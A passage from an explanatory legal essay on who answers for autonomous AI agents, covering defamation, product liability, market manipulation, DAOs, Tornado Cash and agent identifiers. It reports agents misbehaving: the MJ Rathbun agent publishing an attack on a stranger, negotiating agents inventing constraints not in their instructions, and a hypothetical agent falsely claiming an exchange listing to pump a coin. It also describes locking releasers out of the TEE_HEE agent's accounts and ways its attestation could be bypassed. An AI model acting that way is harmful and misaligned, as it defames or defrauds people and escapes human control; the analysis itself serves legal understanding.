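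The ruling is more of a threat than a help to the operator of an agent like Rathbun, even though the company issuing the instructions succeeded on appeal. If the agent is a tool, someone was using it, and that person is most likely the operator. But Comet's users had asked the assistant to shop, so the court had no reason to consider who "accesses" a site that an agent visits on its own initiative.

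The judges limited their decision to the CFAA, its Californian counterpart and the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In comments below McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much a software provider does for its users. Past some undefined point, the provider would itself be acting. A software trade association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when the company running an agentic tool must answer for it, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, according to Yona (2026) on the legal site FindLaw. The trade site Everything-PR reports that the court refused on 10 September and that the case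 is returning to the district court.

### Escaped animals

Writers on AI often use animal law as a model because a keeper of dangerous animals can be liable for an attack he neither controlled nor foresaw. At common law, someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the harm that tigers characteristically do, however well he built the cage. The owner of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if he knew that the particular animal was dangerous. A keeper usually remains liable after the animal escapes, because the risk of escape is much of what makes keeping a tiger dangerous.

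Under England's Animals Act 1971, a person who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. A similar rule for AI agents would defeat most disclaimers, because a releaser could not end their responsibility by declaring the agent free. But the Act applies only to animals, and no court appears to have extended it to software.

Gervais and Nay take the comparison with animals to show that courts can deal with purposeful behaviour without deciding whether the creature has a mind. When a bull gores somebody, courts have generally put the risk on its owner instead of attributing intent to the bull. They see one important difference in that people chose an AI system's design and objectives, whereas nobody engineered the bull. If anything, this strengthens the case for holding somebody responsible for the AI.

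Other differences make the animal rules awkward to apply. A tiger has one body and usually one keeper, whereas an agent depends on a model provider, a framework and a host machine, and anyone who obtains its files can start a second copy. The original operator may have no part in what the copy does. Judges also know roughly what tigers are like, but the same language model can be harmless under one set of instructions and dangerous under another, so there is no obvious list of dangerous models. Finally, the animal rules developed around physical harm such as bites, trampling and ruined crops. An American court that applied strict liability to something an agent wrote would run into the constitutional limits on defamation claims.

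The rule for dogs, which makes an owner strictly liable if he knew the animal was dangerous, is more promising than the rule for tigers, which makes him strictly liable whether he knew or not. The dog rule would make little difference to an operator whose agent had caused no trouble before, but a great deal to one who had seen his agent attack somebody and left it running, as Rathbun's operator did for six days.

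### Intent without personhood

Negligence does not cover every wrong an agent might commit. Fraud, for instance, normally requires that someone knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If an agent makes a false statement to a buyer and no human knew about it, the claim may fail because nobody had the required state of mind. Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat the agent's conduct as intentional in such cases and attribute it to the people behind the agent, without treating the agent as a legal person.

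Gervais and Nay argue that judges have always been pragmatic about intent, and that the law uses it to decide who bears the consequences. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm insisted he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour would have seemed serious to a reasonable person. Companies have no minds, but courts convict them based on what their employees knew and did. American statutes on electronic contracts let a program conclude a deal that no human reviews at the time.

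They distinguish three layers of legal analysis. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights, attribution concerns whose act or intention something counts as, and governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. An AI system can matter to attribution even if it has no legal status. For attribution, they offer five factors for deciding whether to treat a system's behaviour as intentional. The right-hand column below applies them to the MJ Rathbun agent.

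| Factor | What a court would examine | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Whether the system chose its own means without human control at the time | Probably strong, if the operator's account is true |
| Goal persistence | Whether it adapted to obstacles and kept going | Strong: it reworked failing code and reposted a broken link |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design encouraged people to trust it | Weak, though some readers believed the article |
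| Opacity | Whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted | Strong: no outsider has its full history |
| Deployment context | Whether it worked in a sensitive field or with vulnerable people | Weak: a volunteer software project |

No factor is decisive, and the answer may differ between areas of law. An agent's conduct could count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a prosecution. Opacity is the factor most likely to count against a secretive operator. Gervais and Nay suggest that if a defendant controlled a system's deployment and cannot explain its behaviour, courts might draw an adverse inference or require less proof from the claimant.

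Gervais and Nay support the framework with two experiments. In one, agents faced cascading failures in 50 trials and never drifted from their objective. In the other, negotiating agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The evidence is thin. Claude Code, itself an AI agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering. They present this as a further illustration of autonomy, but it also means somebody else needs to check the results.

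Gervais and Nay argue that attribution differs from legal personhood, though critics might equate the two. A legal person gets a full set of rights and duties at once, while attribution works one doctrine at a time and gives the AI no rights. Attributing the agent's conduct to its operator also gives the court someone it can fine. Gervais and Nay think personhood would be worse for victims, since it would let people shift blame to an entity that cannot pay or be punished.

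The proposal's basis in agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, has two problems. First, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules, takes an agent to be a person, and its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Second, when an employer answers for an employee's fraud, a human employee intended the fraud. Attributing intent to an operator when no human had it is a larger step than the comparison with employers suggests.

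For ordinary negligence the five factors add little, because negligence doesn't require intent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Gervais and Nay discuss, treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Courts can then hold people to a standard of reasonable behaviour, which is enough to deal with Tom. The five factors are useful in claims such as fraud, but only once somebody has identified the principal.

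Gervais and Nay are more restrained on criminal law. They would ask whether the person, in deciding to deploy the system, consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is the usual American definition of recklessness. They also suggest that legislatures could create narrow offences of endangering others by deploying a badly controlled system, so that prosecutors could act before harm occurs. But they warn against stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far, and think civil liability and regulation will often be more suitable.

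### A defamation claim over a post the operator never read

Suppose Ben, an American, runs an agent that reviews restaurants on his blog. It falsely posts that Maria Holt, who owns a small café, was fined for selling spoiled meat. Ben had not read the post, and Holt sues him for defamation.

A claimant needs a false statement of fact that harms her reputation. "She was fined" would qualify if false, because anyone can check it, but "Her café is dismal" is an opinion. Attacks by agents are likely to mix the two, so she may win on some sentences and lose on others.

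She must also prove publication, meaning that the defendant intentionally or negligently communicated the statement to at least one other person. Ben's argument that the agent published it is unlikely to work, because a program can't be a defendant and Ben both controlled the blog and gave the agent the power to post. His position gets worse once Holt emails him to complain. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who knows that defamatory matter is on display on his property and unreasonably fails to remove it can be liable. The rule comes from cases about physical places such as a tavern wall, and it is uncertain how far it extends to web pages.

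The fact that nobody read the post before it was published matters most to the question of fault. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), American states cannot impose liability for defamation without fault where the subject is of public concern, and a private person such as Holt generally has to show at least negligence. A jury could well find it negligent to let software publish accusations about named people without anyone reading them.

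If Holt were a celebrity chef, she would probably count as a public figure. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), she would then have to prove that Ben knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court explained that recklessness means actually having serious doubts about the truth. Ben had no such doubts because he never saw the sentence. Perversely, the less an operator reads, the safer he is from claims by public figures. Holt's best reply would be that Ben knew his agent invented facts and let it publish anyway. The law is unsettled on whether that general awareness amounts to recklessness about a particular sentence.

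Ben may also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that came from another "information content provider". Section 230 very probably protects the company hosting Ben's blog. Ben is a user of that service, so he could argue that the post came from somebody else. But an information content provider must be a person or entity responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information, and the agent is not a person. If Ben points to the company behind the model, Holt can answer that Ben was partly responsible himself, because he chose the subject and set the agent to write about it.

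Recent cases on algorithms also make immunity less likely for Ben. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, which Gervais and Nay cite, the Third Circuit treated a platform's algorithmic recommendations as the platform's own expression. That case involved a large company choosing which videos to show. There appears to be no appellate ruling on an operator whose own agent wrote the text, so Ben would be unwise to count on immunity.

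### When the model provider or the framework's authors might answer instead

A victim may prefer to sue the model provider, which has money and a known address. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers shape a system's behaviour through its training and design, while deployers choose the setting, the safeguards and the users. Under this approach, a provider's risk of liability is greatest if its model attacks people under ordinary instructions, or if the provider keeps serving an account after a credible complaint.

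The MJ Rathbun agent's configuration was fairly tame, which makes it harder to blame the operator. If a few boastful lines are enough to make a model write an article attacking a stranger, some of the fault may lie with the model. But the operator had switched between several providers, so a claimant would first have to find out whose model wrote the article.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the accusation and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes. Readers of a public blog get no such warning, so the ruling offers little guidance on a post like Ben's.

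Product liability may be another way to hold a releaser responsible. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside the strict rules for defective products. Gervais and Nay see this changing. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned the death of a boy who had used a chatbot. In an early ruling, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the app's design to go forward.

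Developers who publish a free agent framework are less likely targets for a claim. They have no account records for the agent and cannot stop it, and the person who installed it made most of the decisions. A claimant might still have an argument if the framework came with a dangerous default setting or the developers concealed a serious flaw. The disclaimer in an open-source licence would not bind the claimant, but he would still have to persuade a court that volunteers who publish code owe a duty to everyone an installation might harm. No court appears to have decided this for an agent framework.

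In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Like the directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, though the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The main change for AI is that software expressly counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. A court deciding whether a product is defective must take into account its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later while it still controls the product, for instance through updates. So the maker of a dangerous learning machine could not escape liability merely by showing that the machine had learned the behaviour in use, as Matthias's lift did.

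The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. They must also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive when its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a framework are generally safe from claims under the directive. If a company builds their code into a commercial product and the code is defective, the victim can claim against the company but not the volunteers. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does requiring personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility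 or interoperability.

The directive will be of little use, though, for most of the harms ownerless agents have caused so far. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Someone whose family photographs were wiped by a defective agent product might have a claim against the product's manufacturer, but a person in Shambaugh's position would have no claim for the damage to his reputation. A hobbyist who merely runs an agent is also not its manufacturer. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which Gervais and Nay describe as creating a rebuttable presumption of causality in AI cases, but later withdrew it. A European victim of a careless operator must therefore rely mainly on the relevant member state's law.

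## Agents that hold their own accounts and money

MJ Rathbun damaged a reputation, but that case involved no money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X, has held cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in Wellington, New Zealand, released it and has always given his name, so the bot is easy to trace to him. It is harder to say how much of what it posted was his doing, and who would be responsible if buyers lost money on a token it praised.

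### Truth Terminal

The bot grew out of an experiment in which Ayrey left chatbots talking to each other in endless loops, according to Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*. With some goading from him, one conversation produced a mock scripture about Goatse, an obscene image pranksters have shared since 1999. Ayrey then further trained Llama, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of his chats with Claude Opus, which he had been using as a diary. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that about 500 megabytes of text had been enough. He also wrote a program that lets the bot open applications, browse the web and read its feed on X, where it first posted on 17 June 2024. Anyone can download Llama, so no company could shut the bot down by closing an account, the way Anthropic could shut down ColonistOne.

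Ayrey has described his role in Truth Terminal's posts in several ways. In the summer of 2024 he told people that he had the log-ins for the bot's account but did not post to it, the Daily Dot reported. He had deleted two posts, both containing the Goatse image. Later that year he wrote that Truth Terminal "wrote all the tweets itself", according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. By October 2025 he was telling Walker that the bot could not tweet without his input. He said that if it was about to post something horrible, such as a call to riot, he prompted it for more responses and tried to choose the one that best represented its intent.

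These statements can all be true. The model wrote the words, and Ayrey picked which of them to publish. But picking is a considerable power. If a model would endorse a product in a fraction p of its responses, and somebody draws n independent responses, the chance of getting at least one endorsement is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each response has a 10% chance of containing the endorsement, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will contain it. A person who wanted the endorsement could therefore usually get it by choosing among responses, without writing any of the text. Ayrey says he instead checked whether the responses agreed, but outsiders can't see the ones he didn't use.

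Truth Terminal's first money came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a public exchange with him in July 2024, the bot posted that it needed funds for hardware, technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey. Ayrey says Andreessen asked him privately whether the bot was really autonomous and, once satisfied, sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Andreessen has called it a grant with no strings attached. Afterwards the bot posted a list of goals, reproduced by the Daily Dot, one of which was to launch a token and raise $5 million.

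On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a new memecoin. Memecoins are joke cryptocurrencies whose prices depend almost entirely on attention. Ayrey told Walker that neither he nor the bot had created the coin. He asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned GOAT. It endorsed the coin in practically every response, and he approved the tweet. People then sent large amounts of GOAT and other tokens to his wallet and the bot's. Promoters often make such gifts to public figures in the hope of publicity, and Ayrey and the bot both went on to praise the coin.

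People reporting on the bot's fortune often confuse the value of its wallet with the total value of all GOAT tokens. amistrongeryet's *So this went viral yesterday* quotes an early estimate of the wallet's value.

| Date | What the figure covers | Value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Andreessen's gift | $50,000 | Walker |
| About mid-October 2024 | GOAT in the bot's wallet | About $300,000 | amistrongeryet |
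| About mid-October 2024 | All GOAT tokens | $150 million | amistrongeryet |
| About November 2024 | All GOAT tokens | Over $1 billion | Walker |
| Early 2025 | The bot's wallet at its peak | About $50 million or $66 million | Walker, who gives both |
| October 2025 | All GOAT tokens | About $80 million | Walker |

Even the wallet figures are notional. Each is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, and selling that many memecoins at once would push the price down.

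In the statement ChainCatcher reported, Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet himself. He promised to transfer it to a trust or similar entity, and to leave the holdings alone until it had a transparent way of making decisions. He also held 1.25 million GOAT of his own, all received as gifts. These were worth about $1.25 million when the total supply of roughly a billion tokens passed $1 billion in value. He wrote that he had not traded since the coin took off because he knew too much about how the bot worked and trading would be unfair.

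On 29 October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. He says they used forged documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his web domain. Some people suspected that he had staged the takeover, but an independent blockchain investigator supported his account and connected the theft to a larger hacking operation. For three days, posts in Ayrey's name could therefore have moved the market without his involvement.

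In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation for the bot. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the bot's wallet, intellectual property and management. Pandey does not name the reviewer, and the finding does not have the force of a court ruling. It is unsurprising, though, since Ayrey had built the bot, held its keys and approved its posts. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), the foundation was to hold the intellectual property and wallet in the short term, with the eventual aim of making the bot autonomous. Ayrey and a financial committee discussed how to manage the assets, so people were still involved in the bot's finances.

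By October 2025 the bot had nearly 250,000 followers, and Ayrey had a team, a research company with venture funding and an organisation called the Truth Collective. Walker describes the Truth Collective as a future non-profit that will own the wallets until the law lets AIs own property. Once it owns them, whoever runs it will have to answer for what it does with the money. Ayrey still directed the October 2024 endorsement by approving the tweet, even though the model wrote it and a stranger had minted the coin.

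### Locking the releaser out

Nous Research, a company that develops open AI models, used Truth Terminal as its example of an agent that cannot prove its independence. Ayrey might relay the bot's output faithfully, but he had the password, and nobody could check a promise to forget it. In late 2024, members of Nous Research and of Teleport and Flashbots, two Ethereum projects, built an agent named TEE_HEE to avoid this problem. They put it in a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier, and gave it an X account and a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain.

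The wallet was the easy part. The program generated the key inside the seal and never sent it out. An X account is harder, because a human has to open it and X offers several ways back in. The developers therefore handed it over in stages:

1. They gave the sealed program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password and changed it.
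2. Using a browser inside the seal, the program logged in to X and changed that password too. It linked the X account to the captured email address, then removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. The program issued itself an access token, which lets software read and post without the password, and began tweeting every 30 minutes.

The second stage closes the kind of gap that Ayrey's hackers used. Anyone who controls the email address or phone number behind an account can usually reset its password, so changing only the password would have achieved little.

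Outsiders can check the seal through remote attestation. The processor signs a certificate containing a fingerprint, or hash, of the exact software running inside and a short message from that software. TEE_HEE's certificate dates from just after the password change and includes the name of the X account. A sceptic can download and build the published code, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. If the hashes match and the signature traces back to Intel, which made the processor, that code took over that account.

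This is much better evidence than a disclaimer, but somebody has to check it. The developers' post still has "TODO" where it should say where to find the certificate, the packaged program and the virtual machine, although it links to the code and the hash elsewhere. The certificate also doesn't show whether the code is sensible. If a releaser wrote an instruction to praise a particular coin every week into the program before sealing it, the attestation would still be valid.

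The developers could also regain control. After seven days, the program printed its passwords to a log so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. They acknowledge that they could also shut down the machine at any time. Several others kept some power too.

| Party | What it could still do to TEE_HEE |
|---|---|
| Authors of the code | Decide the instructions, schedule and recovery date before launch |
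| Host of the machine | Stop it, though not log in to it |
| Intel | Undermine the seal through a design flaw or a leaked signing key |
| X | Suspend the account, delete posts or give somebody else access |
| Email company | Take back the address that X uses for password resets |
| OpenRouter, which passes the agent's requests to language models | Refuse the requests or alter the replies |

OpenRouter's power is the biggest problem for the claim of autonomy. The language model ran outside the seal, and the developers say openly that they relied on OpenRouter to handle their requests faithfully. If someone there had substituted a different reply, the agent would have posted it, and the attestation would not have revealed the change. The host may be able to do more than switch the machine off. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone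 with physical access to a server extract secrets and forge attestations using less than $1,000 of equipment.

A good seal can therefore support a claim that the releaser did not direct a particular post during the sealed week. It does not relieve him of responsibility, and neither would destroying the only password, so the seven-day limit was a sensible precaution.

### Pumping a coin without meaning to

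Rules against market manipulation often require intent, which makes them hard to apply to an agent's trades. Securities fraud requires an intent to deceive or, in most American courts, recklessness. Spoofing, a crime on the futures markets, is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Traders constantly cancel orders for innocent reasons, so only that intent distinguishes spoofing from lawful trading.

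Courts can find intent behind what a program does if a person designed it to do that. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld the first criminal conviction for spoofing. Michael Coscia's software had placed large orders and cancelled them within fractions of a second. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy and pump the market. But an agent told only to make money might arrive at the same method by itself, and then no programmer could testify that anyone had asked for it.

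Suppose Lena gives an agent $5,000 and tells it to make as much as it can from memecoins. It buys a token, falsely posts that a big exchange is about to list it, and sells when the price jumps. If Lena had told the agent to talk up whatever it bought, she would be in much the same position as Coscia. If she found out afterwards and let it do the same with another token, she was at least reckless the second time. If she never looked, the buyers would have to argue that letting such an agent post unsupervised was reckless in itself, or ask the court to attribute the agent's apparent intent to her, as Gervais and Nay propose. A negligence claim might not help them, because courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

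Some rules apply regardless of intent. American consumer law forbids deceptive advertising even if the advertiser didn't mean to deceive, and it calls for endorsers to disclose a financial interest that buyers would not assume. Stockbrokers must keep controls on automated trading. In 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm about $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, without claiming that anyone intended harm. But that rule applies to brokers, and an agent with its own wallet can trade on a decentralised exchange without a broker.

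Federal law also makes anyone who sells an unregistered security liable to the buyer, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court has held that sellers include anyone who successfully solicits the purchase at least partly for their own financial benefit or that of the security's owner. Someone who approves an agent's endorsement of a token while holding a large amount of it received as a gift comes fairly close to that description. But the law applies only if the token is a security, and in February 2025 the SEC's staff said that memecoins generally are not. That view does not bind courts, but it makes such claims less attractive.

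No regulator appears to have brought a case over GOAT. Angry investors on X called Ayrey a scammer, but the fall in the coin's price is not evidence of fraud, and "I endorse this" makes almost no factual claim. Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, was more worried about imitators. He did not suggest that Ayrey had broken the law, but he thought the project showed how such tools would soon be used "to convince people to send their owners money".

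Where programs trade only with other programs, even a deliberate trick may not be fraud. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in 12 seconds from bots that profit by buying tokens just ahead of other people's large orders. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*, the brothers placed eight bait orders in Ethereum's public queue. They ran one of the computers that take turns assembling transactions into blocks. When its turn came, it signed a defective header and received the contents of a block in return. The brothers left the bots' purchases in the block but replaced the bait orders with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

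A jury failed to agree in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers a year later. Wire fraud requires a material false statement, and she found none. Placing an order in a public queue does not promise that it will go through, and the service that released the block had never checked the defective fields. This reasoning would help an operator whose agent exploited other traders' bots, but it would help Lena much less, because her agent told people in plain English that an exchange was about to list the token.

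### Organisations without a leader

Courts have already dealt with founders who gave up control so that there would be nobody to sue. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members vote with tokens, usually on changes to software that handles money. Its founders can say that the software runs itself and the community decides everything else.

In 2021, the founders of bZx, which offered leveraged trading in cryptocurrency, transferred control from their company to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later called Ooki. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), one founder told the community that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be nothing the founders could do. The CFTC accused the company and the DAO of running an unregistered trading business. The company and its two founders settled in September 2022 for $250,000.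 The DAO had no address, so the CFTC served its lawsuit through the help box on the website and a post in the members' forum.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a federal judge in California accepted this as valid service and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a legal category that covers informal groups such as clubs. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website closed. Other organisations filed arguments about service, but nobody appeared for the DAO to contest the claims, so the judgment is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

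Customers also sued over a theft from the same software. A hacker had tricked one of the developers into giving away his access, and the customers argued that the DAO's members owed them a duty to keep their deposits safe. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports that the customers alleged each defendant was a general partner and so individually liable for the entire loss. The court declined to dismiss the whole case.

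*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended the idea to investors. Lido pools customers' ether and uses it to help run Ethereum in exchange for rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued, claiming the tokens were unregistered securities, according to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). The defendants replied that Lido was software and could not be sued. In November 2024 the court ruled that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. Under California law, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they don't intend to.

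Three venture capital firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, therefore had to defend against the claim as possible partners. The court relied mainly on the allegation that they had "meaningfully participated" in governing Lido, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024). It dismissed a fourth investor because the complaint included too little about what that firm had done. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, notes that the case might still fail, because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss and so had to assume that the complaint was true. If the ruling stands, he thinks, buying a token could bring potentially limitless liability for the organisation's existing debts.

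These cases also apply to agents whose supporters vote on what they do. If token holders choose an agent's goals and share its profits, they look much like the alleged partners in *Lido*, and the fact that the agent picks the individual trades won't help them. Mere donors are safer. Andreessen's firm was a defendant in *Lido* because of its alleged part in governance, whereas he gave Truth Terminal money and, by his own account, asked for nothing in return. GOAT's buyers had no votes over the bot either.

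The partnership cases are of little use when one person releases an agent alone, because a partnership needs at least two people and an agent isn't a person. But a claimant who can find the releaser can sue him directly.

### Contracts that nobody can own

The best legal support for calling software ownerless comes from *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The case concerned Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that mixes users' coins so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the authorities said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, much of it for North Korean hackers. Six users sued because the sanctions also stopped them from using it for lawful purposes.

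Tornado Cash consists largely of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run whenever someone sends them a transaction. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change the most important ones. The relevant statute lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that these unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. An owner can keep other people out, but nobody could stop anyone, including North Korean hackers, from using the contracts. The judges acknowledged the harm but left it to Congress to update the statute.

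The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month a district court in Texas declared that imposing them had been unlawful.

A released agent probably differs from Tornado Cash in the ways that mattered to this ruling, so the ruling may not help the person who released it. Tornado Cash's contracts run on thousands of computers and will do so for as long as Ethereum exists, whereas TEE_HEE ran on one machine that its makers could unplug. The contracts were also open to everybody, while only the program that holds the key can use a sealed wallet. Nous Research describes TEE_HEE's control of its accounts as "exclusive ownership". A court would not accept a program as the owner, but it might well decide that such a wallet is property and look for the person it belongs to.

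The Fifth Circuit also decided only what the Treasury could sanction. It did not consider whether the people who wrote Tornado Cash were responsible for what it did, which is the question that matters to victims.

### Authors of code that other people misuse

In *Risley v. Uniswap*, buyers of fraudulent tokens sued the people behind the exchange where they had bought them. The Uniswap Protocol is a set of smart contracts that lets anyone offer a token and anyone else buy it, at a price the software calculates. Some issuers drove up demand and then sold their holdings, and others emptied the pool of funds that gave their token its value. The buyers didn't know who the issuers were, so they sued Uniswap Labs, its chief executive Hayden Adams and its investors. The buyers said these defendants knew about the scams and stood to profit from the fees.

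The plaintiffs lost on the federal claims. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that the tokens were securities, but held that Labs had not sold them, because the issuers kept title until someone bought the tokens. It also held that Adams's posts praising the platform were too remote from the purchases to count as soliciting them. The judges compared the software to a stock exchange, which is not liable for every fraudulent share traded on it. They agreed with the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under the Exchange Act when somebody else misuses the platform. They sent the state-law claims back to her in an order that sets no precedent.

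Failla dismissed those claims too in March 2026, with prejudice, so the buyers cannot file them again. Aiding a fraud requires actual knowledge of it and substantial assistance, as Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* explains. General warnings about scams did not show that the defendants knew about these particular tokens, and creating a place where fraud could happen did not count as helping to commit it.

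This reasoning suits the developers of an agent framework, who publish a general tool and know nothing about any particular installation, but it doesn't suit the person who releases an agent. Uniswap's contracts filled in the terms of trades that other people had chosen to make. If an agent picks a token, buys it and writes the advertisement, there may be no third party to blame, and the releaser can't compare himself to a stock exchange. He would also have to account for any specific warning he had received. Someone who gets an email about a false post his agent made knows far more than Uniswap did about any one scam.

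The prosecution of Roman Storm, one of the three founders of Tornado Cash, shows what can happen to a developer who stays involved. Prosecutors charged him in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the others. Prosecutors maintain that besides writing the software, he deployed, maintained and updated it, and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it.

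Storm asked for an acquittal on every count, and his motion went to Failla, the judge in *Risley*. At the hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said it was not, but when she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that could be a crime. "You were better off before you started talking," she told him, according to Crypto Valley Journal, though she warned both sides not to read much into her questions. Storm's lawyers argued that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent.

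She did not rule that day. Prosecutors had asked to retry the two undecided charges in October. Amanda Tuminelli, who runs a cryptocurrency lobby group and attended the hearing, said the judge was considering dates near the end of 2026, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The government's position is not entirely consistent, because after the verdict a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would not approve new charges where software is truly decentralised and only automates trades between users. The Dutch courts have been harsher. In May 2024 one sentenced Storm's colleague Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering, which he appealed. The judge in that case called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals.

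Tornado Cash moved coins on its users' instructions, and the dispute is about how much Storm knew about those users and what he did next. If an agent makes its own choices, there may be no criminal user for the person who released it to assist. Prosecutors would have to show what that person intended or knew about the agent's conduct. The obvious evidence would be any updates they made or profits they took after learning of it.

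Publishing an agent's code, giving up every key and never touching it again is a poor way for a developer to protect himself, although Storm's case might lead a cautious developer to do so. Walking away may weaken a charge that he knowingly helped with a later crime, but it strengthens a claim that he was careless to release something he could not stop.

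## Agent identifiers and the platform rules that could require them

Anyone who looked up MJ Rathbun in February 2026 could learn that it was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, but not who operated it. An agent identifier would close this gap by giving the agent a checkable record of what it is and who answers for it. Researchers have proposed several designs, and one already has hundreds of thousands of registrations, though a registration may lead only to a cryptographic key. Whether identifiers help victims depends largely on platforms, because an operator who wants to hide won't register unless the sites his agent uses require it.

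### What an identifier has to do

An identifier must pick out one running agent, and the obvious labels don't. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a model hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's weights. Two agents running the same release share a hash, and often a version number. Even if Shambaugh had learned exactly which model wrote the article about him, he would only have narrowed the search to everyone who used that model.

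In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attach the identifier to an instance, roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance, much as an aircraft has a model name and a tail number. They tentatively suggest that a session keep its identifier when the user saves and reloads it. If one instance starts others, each new identifier should link back to the original.

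Identifying each session separately suits a chatbot better than an agent like Rathbun. OpenClaw agents keep their character and memory in files that carry over between sessions, and Rathbun's operator rotated between model providers. Each provider could have issued a valid identifier for its own sessions, but nobody could have told from the identifiers that the sessions belonged to the same agent. A long-running agent needs an identifier for the whole installation, including its files and accounts.

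The identifier must also lead to an accountable person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes linking each action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the AI system for users). These parties may well disagree about who should answer for a harm, so the record should state each one's role.

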